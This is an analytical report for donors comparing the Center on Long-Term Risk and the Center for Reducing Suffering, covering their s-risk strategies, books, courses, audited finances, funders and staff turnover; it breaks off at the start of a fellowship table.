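- **Natural s-risks** need nobody to cause them. Wild animals might suffer on a vast number of planets, for instance.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, credits CRS with this three-way division. The division helps show how the two main organizations differ, since CLR's work on AI conflict and malicious personas deals almost entirely with agential s-risks.

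CRS also looks for risk factors, conditions that make many s-risks more likely. Political polarisation is one, because it makes compromise harder and conflicts worse. Others are cruel people in positions of power and a general lack of concern for beings without political representation, such as animals. CRS's proposed remedies include voting reform, citizens' assemblies, public service broadcasting and advocacy for a wider moral circle, any of which might help whatever technology comes next.

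### Should work on s-risks be broad or targeted?

CRS's argument for breadth starts from how little anyone knows. Its staff are unsure whether, when and in what form powerful AI will emerge, so they take no position in the plan on how best to influence it. They also worry that people often disregard less likely possibilities. They cite a study in which participants accepted that the less plausible of two competing hypotheses deserved some weight, but tended to ignore it completely when they made predictions. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AI conflict is the most likely source of astronomical suffering may start to plan as if it were the only one.

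A simple calculation shows what the disagreement with CLR depends on. Suppose that one scenario accounts for a share *p* of all the suffering that a donor expects from s-risks. Targeted work would reduce the suffering from that scenario by a fraction *t*. For the same money, broad work would reduce the suffering from every scenario by a fraction *b*. Broad work then does more good if

*b* > *p* × *t*.

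If AI conflict accounts for 40 per cent of the expected suffering and targeted work would reduce that part by 1 per cent, broad work is better only if it reduces all s-risks by more than 0.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

CLR's argument that powerful AI could lock in its goals, while most other changes fade, suggests a high *p* and a low *b*. CLR's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that such AI agents appear technically feasible within the next few decades. Millions of people also already work to change politics, so a few more may make little difference, while hardly anyone studies threats between AI systems. CRS lists as an open question whether improving politics is too intractable, risky and crowded to be worth the effort.

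But the lock-in argument can also support broad work. If an AI system preserves the values of the society that builds it, a change in those values only has to last until the system is built. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a paper on suffering caused by AI, makes the related point that a system that faithfully follows present-day values could also entrench the neglect of suffering that comes with them. On this view, a campaign that persuades people to care about digital minds could affect the far future through AI, even if it involves no technical work on AI.

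The case for targeted work would be stronger if there were signs that a few AI systems are likely to gain lasting power soon, because slow social change would then come too late. It would also be stronger if researchers found a remedy for spite that needs few resources and keeps working across several very different generations of models. Broad work would look better if AI developed as many specialised services under the control of ordinary institutions, or if historians found that societies which extend legal protection to one neglected group usually go on to protect others and rarely withdraw that protection. It would also look better if researchers kept discovering serious s-risks that nobody had listed, since a targeted programme would have missed them.

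Broad work can also backfire. For example, if many people come to care deeply about digital minds, someone can try to extort concessions from them by threatening to torture digital minds. CRS's research questions include how widening the moral circle might do harm and what might provoke a permanent backlash against animal advocacy.

Uncertainty is a stronger argument for breadth across the field than for having a think tank of about three people provide all of it. A small team that moves between ethics, voting systems, space and AI may not learn enough about any of them to give useful advice. CRS could make better use of its breadth by comparing scenarios and publishing a ranking, with reasons, that others could dispute. Its list of open questions is a starting point, but it does not rank risks or remedies by priority.

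### What the books argue

CRS's main products are books, which readers can get free of charge.

*Suffering-Focused Ethics*, a 2020 book by Magnus Vinding, defends the view that reducing suffering deserves moral priority and works out its implications. One of its main arguments, made in the sixth chapter, is that people can reach this view from very different starting points. The Center for Reducing Suffering illustrates the argument with the Golden Rule. Someone in agony would want others to put aside almost everything else and help, so anyone who follows the rule should regard other people's agony as equally urgent.

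This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only negative utilitarians could care so much about suffering, but it doesn't fully justify a focus on s-risks. The Golden Rule requires people to help someone who is suffering. It gives much less clear guidance on whether preventing misery in the far future matters more than creating happy lives there.

Critics also offer an evolutionary explanation of why suffering seems so important. An animal usually loses more potential offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from one successful mating, so evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. The best possible pleasure might still be as intense as the worst possible pain, and people who had experienced both might weigh them equally. CRS has published a reply to this objection. Even if the two could be equally intense, it would still be an open question whether one person's pleasure can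 make up for another's agony.

There is some evidence that ordinary moral views lean toward Vinding's. CRS cites a 2022 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, who asked people to judge populations of happy and unhappy individuals. Participants generally gave misery somewhat more weight than happiness, even when the researchers described the two as equally intense. This supports a modest asymmetry, but someone who shares it could still think that a large amount of happiness outweighs some terrible suffering.

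**Reasoned Politics**, Vinding's 2022 book, applies the same ethics to political philosophy. He recommends first deciding which values matter and then studying which policies would serve them. Two people who disagree about prison sentences, for instance, might find that they both want fewer victims of violence, and could then look at evidence about reoffending. But people often choose their facts to suit their political side, so the two steps are rarely as separate as the method requires. CRS's staff therefore advise people who want to reduce suffering not to identify with any political tribe.

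**Avoiding the Worst** (2022) is an introduction to s-risks by Tobias Baumann, the other co-founder. He wrote it mainly for longtermists in effective altruism, who he thought were neglecting the subject. No single comprehensive introduction existed at the time. His central claim is that humanity can and should act now to prevent the worst futures, even though nobody can predict them in detail. In March 2023 he discussed the book on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology. It is the most useful of CRS's books for a donor who wants to understand the field.

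**Minimalist Axiologies.** An axiology is a theory of what is good or bad in itself. Teo Ajantaival's book, which CRS released in July 2024, explores theories whose basic standard is "The less this, the better". "This" could be pain, craving, unmet needs or frustrated preferences. On such a theory, friendship and knowledge can still be very valuable, but only because of the problems they prevent or solve.

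One advantage of minimalist theories is that they avoid what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Classical utilitarians subtract total suffering from total happiness, so they have to accept that a world where many people live in torment can be better than a world of very happy people, if the first world also contains enough lives that are barely worth living. Minimalists can reject this because they hold that no number of mildly pleasant lives makes up for the torment.

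Ajantaival's view of value seems to imply that an empty world is as good as a world can get. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that a utopia is clearly better than a void and that any acceptable theory should allow for this. People who share Ajantaival's view can still oppose killing, for example by accepting strict rules against it or a duty to respect consent. CRS's research programme includes the question of how to combine such principles with a concern for suffering.

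Ajantaival has since looked for goals that people can share without settling this dispute. His *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (2025) compares preventing human extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some of the possible results are s-risks. People may disagree about whether to buy more tickets, but they can agree that fewer terrible results would be better. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists two 2025 essays by Vinding on the related problem of how to reduce suffering when nobody can foresee the long-term effects of their actions. One proposes an approach based on virtues.

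**Compassionate Purpose.** Vinding's latest book, published in May 2026, has little to do with s-risks directly. *Compassionate Purpose* presents self-improvement as a way to become better at helping others, above all at reducing extreme suffering. It covers motivation, habits, relationships and self-compassion. The philosopher Peter Singer endorsed the book, and an interview from *Psychology Today*'s website appears in All-Creatures.org's *Book Recommendations, Reviews and Author Interviews* (2026). The book may reach people who would never read about astronomical suffering, and it could help those already working on this grim subject to carry on.

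### Courses and a new interest in AI

CRS ran its first introductory fellowship on s-risks in September 2024, as a free online course that took two to four hours a week for six weeks. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship* (2024) explained that CLR's fellowship concentrated on particular sources of s-risk, such as AI conflict and malevolent people, while CRS's would cover more types of risk and more possible remedies, including better decision-making in institutions. The course also included arguments against working on s-risks and sessions on careers and mental health. CRS hoped that some graduates would go on to CLR's programme or do research themselves.

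A second round, again planned as a six-week online course, followed in February 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). CRS's announcements and fundraising posts do not give the size of either cohort or the number of people who finished.

In the summer of 2026 the staff added a course on suffering-focused ethics. *A new course* (2026) describes it as a complement to the s-risk fellowship, with more attention to the moral arguments on both sides. Participants met in small groups for 90 minutes a week and read for another two or three hours, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering (2026). They could also write a final project and get their facilitator's comments on it.

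The larger change in 2026 was in research. CRS published a set of open questions on AI and space, which its staff expect to be especially important in their near-term work. They are trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. They also plan to start a working group, the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange, in January 2027.

CRS gives its reasons in the 2026 essay *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*. People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape AI, usually want to prevent cyberattacks, economic disruption or human extinction. CRS wants someone to check whether their proposals would also reduce suffering. It would set priorities by asking where AI will affect suffering most, which problems are easiest to solve and which get too little attention.

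So far this is a plan for a field of research. The essay's examples of useful measures include better tests of AI systems, limits on how people use them and international cooperation, all of which governance researchers already support for other reasons. The new approach will show its value when it leads to a recommendation those researchers would have missed. One possibility is legal protection for software that might be able to suffer, since nobody would propose it for national security reasons. Another good test would be a safety rule that lowers extinction risk but makes a cruel dictatorship more likely.

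The new focus also partly conflicts with the old strategy. If both of the next researchers work on AI, CRS will have made the kind of bet its plan warns against, though the staff can fairly say that governance is broader than CLR's technical work and that they still want to cover animals and space. Donors who support CRS for its breadth should ask whether the plan still applies.

### How to judge books and outreach

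Others can usually try to reproduce the result of a paper on language models, but they can't test a book on ethics this way. Citation counts are also a poor measure of work written mostly for readers outside universities. An assessor can still learn quite a lot by looking separately at the quality of the arguments, the people they reached and what those people did afterwards.

The quality of CRS's arguments is fairly easy to check because its writers often reply to named critics. Toby Ord, Johan Gustafsson and Chappell have all written against negative utilitarianism or related views, and CRS has published answers to each. Gustafsson set out to find counterexamples that count against negative utilitarianism but not classical utilitarianism. CRS replies that classical utilitarianism faces matching cases that are even worse. An assessor could ask a philosopher with no ties to either side whether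 one of these replies describes the objection fairly and answers it, since a reader can judge that without agreeing with the conclusion.

The figures on reach are harder to interpret. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2024* (2024) reports that staff handed out 250 copies of *Avoiding the Worst* at one effective altruism conference in London and more than 100 books at another in the Nordic countries, and it puts the year's total, in print and digital form, in the thousands. These figures count the books CRS gave away, and many people who accept free books at conferences never open them.

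Votes and comments at least show that somebody reacted. The EA Forum's *Suffering-focused ethics* page lists 225 points and 117 comments for Vinding's 2022 critique of a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill. CRS's 2024 general introduction to suffering-focused ethics has 59 points and two comments, and the announcement of *Compassionate Purpose* has 97 points and five comments. Readers were evidently more interested in an argument with a famous author than in a neutral introduction. Most people on the forum already know about effective altruism, so these figures don't measure the wider public's interest.

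The most important question is whether readers and students later act differently. In the comments on Vinding's *New book — Compassionate Purpose*, one reader reports that a free book by Vinding brought them into effective altruism two years earlier. CRS hopes for this kind of effect, but a single comment can't show how common it is. For little money, CRS could collect better evidence by asking everyone who took a course what they had planned to do before it and what they were doing a year later. It could then publish the results for the whole group, including those who dropped out. A donor could compare the cost of the course with the number of people who started research, changed jobs or gave money because of it.

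The staff's theory of change, dated December 2025, is a diagram of how their activities should lead to less suffering. Readers can click on each arrow to see the assumptions behind it and how confident the staff are. An assessor could choose the arrow that seems most doubtful, perhaps the one from reading to action, and ask what would make the staff less confident in it.

Another simple check is to compare CRS's plans with what happened. Its 2024 appeal gives the plans for 2025, and *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives those for 2026.

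| Plan | Original date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish *Compassionate Purpose* | 2025, later early 2026 | Published in May 2026 |
| Run a second s-risk fellowship | 2025 | Scheduled for February 2026 |
| Run a course on suffering-focused ethics | 2025 | Ran in July and August 2026 |
| Release an introductory video course | Early 2025 | Plans for 2026 mention only experiments with formats such as video |
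| Become a British charitable incorporated organisation | 2025 | No charity number on its transparency page in late 2026 |

CRS did most of what it promised, though usually at least several months late. Such delays are common in small groups with many part-time staff, and they don't make a book worse. They matter more for the AI governance plans, because a recommendation that arrives after a law has passed may be useless.

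### Help for patients and surveys of the public

The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) shares CRS's moral priority but works on problems where success is much easier to recognize. One of its projects concerns cluster headaches, which patients often describe as the worst pain they have ever felt. In November 2020, OPIS published a policy paper supporting legal access to psilocybin, the active compound in certain mushrooms, as a treatment. The EA Forum's *Pain and suffering* page lists the paper alongside CRS's work on s-risks.

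An assessor can judge such a project by whether governments change their rules, how many patients get the treatment and whether their attacks become less frequent. The paper is only a first step towards these outcomes. OPIS remains active, and its work on morphine in Burkina Faso has gone further. But neither project is likely to affect s-risks much. At most, a society that takes extreme pain seriously in its hospitals might be slightly less willing to ignore it elsewhere, though OPIS's work can be worthwhile without that effect.

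The Sentience Institute's research is closer to the subject, particularly to incidental s-risks, because how well companies treat digital minds may depend heavily on whether the public cares. The institute ran its survey on artificial intelligence, morality and sentience once in 2021 and twice in 2023, collecting 3,500 responses from US adults in total. In 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI systems would deserve respect and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them, but 69 per cent supported a ban on creating such systems.

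These answers required no sacrifice from respondents, most of whom had probably never thought about the question before. Many people say they care about farm animals but still buy meat from factory farms. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat digital minds if kindness made a popular product more expensive. It is more useful for tracking changes in attitudes. If the institute keeps asking the same questions, CRS and others who want to widen the moral circle can check whether public concern is growing, though not whether their own work is the reason.

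## Budgets, donors and what the accounts show

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent £2.36 million in 2024. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) hoped to raise US$200,000 (about £150,000) for its work in 2026. Most of the reliable figures are for CLR, because an independent auditor checks its accounts.

### Income, spending and reserves

CLR publishes both budgets and accounts. The first table contains only actual figures, not budgeted ones. Those in pounds come from the trustees' audited reports, beginning with the Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022).

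| Period | Currency | Income | Spending | Funds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | US dollars | Not given | 28,422 | Not given |
| July 2021 to December 2022 | Pounds | 3,375,081 | 1,720,947 | 1,654,134 |
| 2023 | Pounds | 3,043,328 | 2,007,736 | 2,689,726 |
| 2024 | Pounds | 2,310,362 | 2,355,759 | 2,644,329 |

The years in between are missing because Swiss bodies then handled CLR's money and reported it mostly in Swiss francs. The first British accounts cover almost 18 months, so that row isn't an annual figure. Dividing it by 1.5 wouldn't give a good annual estimate, because CLR moved its operations to the British charity only at the end of 2021 and most of the spending was probably in 2022.

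In April 2026, the Charity Commission's entry for the Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) had no accounts for 2025. CLR filed each earlier year's accounts on 30 or 31 October of the following year, and the Commission marked them all as on time, so the gap is no sign of trouble. The 2025 accounts will probably appear at the end of October 2026.

The second table compares budgeted and actual figures, in pounds. The budgeted figures come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Budget 2022*, *CLR Budget 2023*, *CLR Budget 2024* and *2025 Budget*. The actual figures for 2022 cover the longer first period.

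| Year | Planned income | Actual income | Planned salaries | Actual salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,160,000 | 3,375,081 | 1,068,070 | 760,525 |
| 2023 | 2,060,000 | 3,043,328 | 718,366 | 831,269 |
| 2024 | 2,300,000 | 2,310,362 | 1,002,974 | 750,919 |
| 2025 | 1,973,593 | Accounts due | 721,104 | Accounts due |

CLR's staff drew up two budget scenarios for 2024, and the table uses the more cautious one, which suggested that CLR was about to grow. Income that year was within half a per cent of the budgeted figure, but CLR spent a quarter less on salaries than planned.

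The budgets are also easy to misread. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published its cautious 2024 plan in two currencies, as £2,263,719 and as 2,857,119 dollars, so confusing them produces an error of about a quarter. The 2024 total also includes depreciation, an accounting entry that spreads the cost of things like building work over the years in which they are used, with no cash paid out when it is recorded. CLR's *2025 Budget* gives a total of £1,496,017 without depreciation. On a like-for-like basis, planned spending fell by 29 per cent between the two years, not the 34 per cent found by comparing the printed totals.

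### Why the 2023 budget shrank

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran short of money at the end of 2022. In its appeal for 2023, CLR blamed "recent events" without naming them. The timing fits the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors to effective altruism, but CLR didn't confirm a connection.

CLR's staff cut their original budget for 2023 by 30 per cent, and some took voluntary pay cuts. These and other savings extended CLR's runway (how long its reserves would last at its current rate of spending) to six months. Compared with the 2022 budget, planned pension contributions fell from £79,572 to £5,874, travel fell from £68,200 to £12,500, and the £51,279 for research contractors was removed.

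The accounts for the period help to explain how a charity with £1.65 million in funds could be in this position. About a third of that sum, £569,634, was in fixed assets, mostly improvements to a rented office, and couldn't be spent on salaries. Donors had restricted another £118,787 to grants for other people. CLR had £914,356 in the bank and owed £107,829, so after debts and the restricted money it had about £688,000 to run on.

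CLR then set three fundraising goals. The minimum was $750,000, which would have given it nine months of runway and time to apply to a large institution. The main goal was $2.17 million, which would have given it twelve months and let it partly reverse the cuts. With $3.18 million, it would have had fifteen months and could have hired a few more people. Much of the money would have stayed in the bank, so these sums were not budgets for 2023.

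The shortage didn't last. Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) shows income that year almost £1 million above plan and a surplus of £1.04 million. More than half of the year's donations came from donors with close ties to the charity.

### An expensive office

The Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) shows that CLR's spending rose by 17 per cent in 2024, mainly because of office costs. Staff costs fell from £937,419 to £856,649, so the rise in spending does not imply a matching increase in research.

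In 2024, rent and maintenance cost CLR £602,134, up from £441,025 the year before. CLR also wrote off the remaining £276,703 of its building work and furniture, and set aside £115,000 for dilapidations, the repairs a tenant owes a landlord on leaving. These three items came to £993,837, which was 42 per cent of CLR's spending that year and more than it spent on staff.

In its first accounting period, CLR spent £567,354 on improving the premises. It expected to spread this cost over four years but gave up the lease at the end of 2024. In the 2023 accounts, the trustees wrote that they expected no other significant costs from leaving, but the other costs came to £115,000.

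The trustees don't explain the decision to leave. CLR may have taken the space for a larger team than it could afford after the shortfall. A prospective donor could ask what happened and who approved the building work, because the money would have paid for several researchers for a few years.

CLR has since become cheaper to run. Its remaining office lease commitments fell from £417,047 at the end of 2023 to £57,600 a year later, and its 2025 budget included £153,365 for office, rent and utilities. Total spending in 2024 is a poor guide to CLR's future costs.

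### Working out cost per person and runway

Spending per staff member is a common way to compare research groups. CLR reported an average of 17 staff in 2024, so dividing its total spending by 17 gives £138,574 each. A fairer figure takes a few more steps:

1. Start with total spending of £2,355,759.
2. Subtract £137,486 in grants, because CLR gave that money to others.
3. Subtract depreciation of £281,849 and the £115,000 for dilapidations, which were not costs of running the organization that year. This leaves £1,821,424.
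4. Divide by 17. The result is about £107,000.

Even this figure includes the high rent, and the number 17 is doubtful. The trustees say they adjusted it for part-time work, but the equivalent figure for 2023 was 12.7, and a rise of a third in staff numbers would be odd when staff costs fell. The 17 may be a headcount instead. CLR used a headcount in its first accounts, which gave an average of 15 staff, and restated that figure as 9 a year later. If the adjusted number for 2024 was still 12.7, the cost per person was about £143,000.

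At the end of 2024, CLR had £2,520,823 in the bank. Subtracting debts of £198,678 and restricted funds of £127,507 leaves £2,194,638. This would last 14 months at the adjusted 2024 spending rate of about £152,000 a month, between 17 and 18 months on the 2025 budget, or 11 months at the unadjusted 2024 rate.

The trustees' rule is to keep at least three months of operating expenses in CLR's bank accounts, and at least six months counting money that others owe CLR or hold for it. When they signed the accounts in October 2025, they put reserves on this wider measure at more than 12 months of expenses. CLR was therefore in no immediate danger, and a donation was more likely to help it expand than to keep it open.

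### Who pays for CLR

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) names four institutional donors on its transparency page, in addition to individuals. One is Macroscopic Ventures, the Swiss grantmaker introduced earlier. Another is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, a large American funder with a long record in AI safety. The other two are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety, and Community Foundation Ireland. Community foundations often pass on money for private donors, so the Irish foundation may not be the one that decided to fund CLR.

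CLR doesn't say on this page how much each of them gave. The accounts separate donations from grants, and in 2024 grants made up 92 per cent of the two combined. But the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and other intermediaries passed on gifts to CLR, so some of the money listed as grants may have originally come from individuals.

The most useful evidence about who supports CLR is a note in its accounts on related parties. These are people or organizations with close ties to a charity, such as a trustee or a company that a trustee controls. Accounting standards require charities to disclose what they receive from related parties so that readers can consider these ties.

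| Period | All donations and grants | From related parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3,375,025 | £2,731,439 | 81% |
| 2023 | £3,031,864 | £1,631,234 | 54% |
| 2024 | £2,266,144 | £471,584 | 21% |

CLR seems to have become much less dependent on donors connected to it. These related parties gave £1.16 million less in 2024 than in 2023, which more than accounts for the fall in income, while other donors gave about 28 per cent more. This is encouraging because people with no stake in an organization usually find it easier to stop supporting bad work.

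But part of the change may only be in how donors are classified. A donor can stop counting as a related party when a board member leaves, even if its gifts stay the same, and CLR's chair resigned in July 2023. EAF also transferred money to CLR while winding down in 2024.

The note doesn't show the largest donor's share either. It combines all the related donors without naming them, and a single unrelated funder could have supplied most of the other 79 per cent. A donor worried about this can ask CLR what share of its income came from its largest funder and how long that funder has promised to continue. The trustees list the loss of funding among CLR's main risks and say they monitor how diverse its income is, so they should be able to answer.

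### The links with Macroscopic Ventures

CLR's trustees describe the charity as affiliated with Macroscopic Ventures, which gives it money. CLR has also advised Macroscopic on its grants in the past, so some of the funder's priorities may have come from CLR. CLR's accounts don't record what the advice was or whether Macroscopic followed it. They also don't explain where Macroscopic gets its money, so anyone who wants to know would have to ask Macroscopic.

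The two organizations also share a founder, Jonas Vollmer. He co-founded CLR in 2013 and was once its co-executive director, according to CLR's *Team* page. He later co-founded Macroscopic and helped lead it. He joined the board of the British charity on the day it was registered, and the Charity Commission still listed him as a trustee in April 2026.

CLR now lists Vollmer as an adviser and no longer as a trustee, which weakens one personal link between donor and recipient. But Jesse Clifton, CLR's former executive director, sits on the current board and works as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, which creates another link.

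This is not improper in itself. Trustees are unpaid, CLR has a policy on conflicts of interest, and a funder who knows CLR well may be more patient with research that takes years to show results.

Still, outsiders could ask whether Clifton leaves the room when CLR's board discusses money from Macroscopic, and whether he takes part in Macroscopic's decisions about CLR. They could also ask what CLR would do if Macroscopic changed its priorities, because CLR might lose both a source of income and a sympathetic board member.

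### What the CLR Fund pays for

CLR makes grants through the CLR Fund to outside researchers who work on CLR's priorities. Donors can restrict a gift to the fund, and CLR must then keep it separate from the money it uses for salaries and rent. The board appoints the committee that chooses the grants, and two board members sit on it.

For several years CLR also recommended grants that EAF then paid from Switzerland. These do not appear in CLR's own spending.

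| Period | Grants that CLR paid | Grants that EAF paid on CLR's advice |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | None | 9, worth 304,350 dollars |
| 2023 | 3, worth £31,533 | 4, worth £63,900 |
| 2024 | 3, worth £128,874 | 4, worth £9,724 |

The fund has given less than CLR planned. CLR budgeted £150,000 a year for the fund's grants in 2022 and 2023, but in 2023 the two organizations together paid only about £95,000. At the end of 2024 the fund held £127,507, roughly the amount it granted that year.

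The recipients are mostly individuals. In 2023 one grant paid for an academic to take time off teaching to study cooperative AI, and another paid for an independent researcher to travel to London to work with others in the field. In 2024 the fund paid for a former CLR summer fellow to finish a master's degree, and covered someone's living expenses during a project on safe Pareto improvements. Such grants can keep a promising person in a field with very few jobs. They also tend to go to people CLR already knows, so a donor might ask how many applications come from strangers and how many of those succeed.

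The Center on Long-term Risk reported two totals for its 2024 grants, £128,874 in the trustees' text and £137,486 in the financial notes, and did not explain the £8,612 difference. The difference is small, but it shows why an assessor should read the notes as well as the summary.

Grants also make it easy to count the same money more than once. If EAF gave CLR £100,000 and CLR gave £20,000 of it to a student, the money could appear as £100,000 of spending by EAF, £100,000 by CLR and £20,000 by the student. Adding these together would give £220,000, when the field had spent only £100,000. The cost of CLR's own research also excludes everything it gave to others.

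### The appeals for 2026

On 4 December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000 to hire one to three empirical researchers for its work on personas, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. The money was also meant to pay for experiments that need a lot of computing power and to keep reserves at 12 months.

The 400,000 dollars was the amount CLR still needed for its 2026 budget. At the exchange rate CRS used that winter, it was about £300,000, a fifth of CLR's planned spending for 2025. By its own count, CLR's staff cost about £50,000 each in 2024. Three to five new people might therefore cost £150,000 to £250,000 a year before computing and office space, so the request was reasonable for that plan.

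It is less clear why CLR needed help to maintain its reserves. Its 2025 budget included a surplus of £477,576. If CLR achieved that, the money it could freely use would have grown to about £2.7 million by the end of the year, enough for 21 months at the planned rate of spending. Either income fell short in 2025, or the staff intended to spend far more in 2026. The 2025 accounts should show whether income fell short. Donors need a 2026 budget to see whether the staff planned to spend more, but in October 2026 the latest budget on CLR's transparency page was still for 2025.

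CLR has not reported on that page whether it raised the $400,000. It now employs a research community manager, a post much like the coordinator it wanted, so it had enough money for at least some of its plans. But it could have paid for the post from its reserves rather than from the appeal. CLR may report the result in its next appeal, probably in December 2026 if it keeps to last year's timing.

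The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) made its own appeal that winter. It planned to use the first 100,000 dollars to keep its key staff. With 200,000 dollars, it could support the equivalent of three full-time people, expand its fellowship and hold more events in person. Donations were therefore much more urgent before it reached 100,000 dollars.

CRS's target works out to about $67,000 (£50,000) per full-time post, less than half of CLR's adjusted cost per person. The comparison is rough because CRS's figure is planned spending and CLR's is actual spending. CRS also doesn't run experiments on language models, which need expensive computing.

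When CRS published this target, it didn't say how much it had raised. In late 2026 it appealed for 100,000 dollars to hire AI or space researchers, but that money was for new positions, so it doesn't show whether the earlier appeal met its target.

CRS says all its money comes from individual donors, although it was considering applying to other funders. It therefore avoids the institutional ties that complicate CLR's finances, but its income may still be insecure. The donors could be several hundred people who each give a little, or two or three who could force the organization to close if they stopped giving. CRS could clarify this without naming anyone by publishing the number of donors and the share of its income that came from the largest one.

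## Staff, leadership changes and research fellowships

In their appeals for 2026, the organizations mostly requested money to hire or keep staff. At groups this small, one departure can end a line of research, so an assessor needs to know who works there and how often people leave. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) makes this fairly easy because it names its staff and all its past research fellows.

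### What the team page shows

In November 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed nine staff. Managing director Tristan Cook runs the organization with a research community manager and an operations manager. Anthony DiGiovanni and Paul Knott do conceptual research. Niels Warncke, Maxime Riché, Vili Kohonen and Anton Gonzalvez-Hawthorne are the empirical team. CLR also has four research affiliates, who choose their own topics, and six trustees.

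CLR employs its affiliates, so its headcount could be nine or 13, depending on whether they are counted. Anyone calculating spending per person for 2026 needs to know which number the accounts use.

An older copy of the Center on Long-Term Risk's team page lists 12 staff. The copy is undated but probably from early 2024, because it includes a community manager who started around December 2023 and leaves out the 2024 fellows. Only four of the 12 (Cook, DiGiovanni, Knott and Riché) were still on the staff in November 2026. Two others had become trustees and one an adviser, and the remaining five no longer appear on the page. Eight people therefore left the staff in under three years, or about a quarter of the team each year. Some turnover is normal when many staff are early in their careers, but these eight included the executive director and the head of operations.

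The list of advisers has changed too. The older copy included several outsiders, among them a mathematician, a law scholar and two philosophy professors. All six advisers in November 2026 had helped found CLR or worked for it, so a donor who wants an independent opinion of its research will have to ask someone else.

Team pages can also mislead about people on leave. Daniel Tan, who led the work on inoculation prompting, has been on sabbatical since May 2026 to work with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that summer that the move might become permanent. His name is missing from the November staff list, but that doesn't show whether he has resigned.

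### Changes at the top

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has changed its leadership structure several times since it took its present name. Jonas Vollmer left in June 2020, and the staff then tried out a new director. By the end of 2021, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, Jesse Clifton, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo were lead researchers with wide authority over their own areas. Kokotajlo left in 2022. CLR went back to a single executive director in 2023, when Clifton took the job. Three staff left and two joined that year.

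Clifton stepped down in January 2025, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) published his unusually frank reasons. Over the previous year he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning that nobody can tell whether to expect such efforts to reduce or increase total suffering. The three other members of the conceptual team, DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton thought he shouldn't lead an organization whose main purpose he doubted, so he moved most of his effort to grantmaking, including grants for animal welfare.

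Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became interim research director. Taylor planned to spend four months exploring other options. Both agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and said that the low probability of the outcomes CLR wants to prevent makes the problem worse, but they thought the work should continue.

Taylor left at the end of August 2025 for a research post at Forethought. She said she expected to do more good on other longtermist priorities, largely because she does not hold suffering-focused ethics, according to a footnote. Cook has led CLR alone since then, and Warncke took over the empirical research.

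In eight months, CLR lost one leader who doubted that its work could be expected to help and another who did not share its ethics. Organizations usually give donors only a vague reason for a departure, so CLR deserves credit for publishing both reasons. Clifton's reason is more serious for donors, because he accepted CLR's goal and had spent six years working on it.

Both former leaders are now trustees. The Charity Commission listed neither of them in April 2026, so they seem to have joined the board between then and November. A third trustee, Stefan Torges, is a former director of operations, so at least half the board once worked for CLR. Trustees who have doubted the mission may ask harder questions than enthusiasts would. They could also steer CLR towards general AI safety, which its broad legal purposes would allow. A donor who gives specifically to prevent s-risks could ask the board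 whether it expects CLR to keep that priority.

There is less public information about how staff feel. In 2021, the few who answered rated how much they enjoyed being part of CLR at 7.7 on average, close to the two previous years. They generally thought the board was effective, though they disagreed about how well it had handled one incident. By the end of 2022, CLR was no longer measuring morale with numbers. Applicants would learn more by talking to two or three people who have left.

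### Research that depends on one person

DiGiovanni leads the agenda on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and no one else on staff works mainly on it. The group working on conflict had seven members at the end of 2022, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022). Of those seven, only DiGiovanni and Riché remain on staff, and Riché is now on the empirical team.

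Having so few people on a subject has already caused problems at CLR. In 2021 its work on malevolent actors fell behind because a key staff member was ill for most of the year. When Kokotajlo left in 2022, he and Cooper had many ideas they had not written up. Much of the SPI research is also unpublished, so if DiGiovanni left, a successor would need his notes and probably his help.

The risk is smaller than it looks from the staff list. Caspar Oesterheld, who first developed surrogate goals, advises CLR, and Clifton knows the subject as well as anyone. Nathaniel Sauerberg, an outside researcher who has published on SPIs, supervised a fellow on the topic in 2026. But none of the three works on the agenda as a staff member.

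DiGiovanni was also among the researchers who shared Clifton's doubts by January 2025. SPIs may appeal to someone with those doubts because, by definition, they leave no bargaining party worse off, though promoting them could still have bad side effects. Anyone considering a job on his team should ask him what he thinks now.

### The summer fellowship

CLR finds new researchers mainly through a summer fellowship. Fellows work full-time for eight weeks, usually in London, on their own project or one of CLR's. They get a mentor and a monthly stipend. Applicants go through four stages: a short form, a set of longer questions, a paid research test that takes about eight hours, and an interview.

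The table combines CLR's list of fellows with the application figures in its reviews and announcements. The last column counts fellows who, according to CLR's pages, later became staff or affiliates.

| Year | Applications | Offers | Fellows listed | Later worked at CLR |
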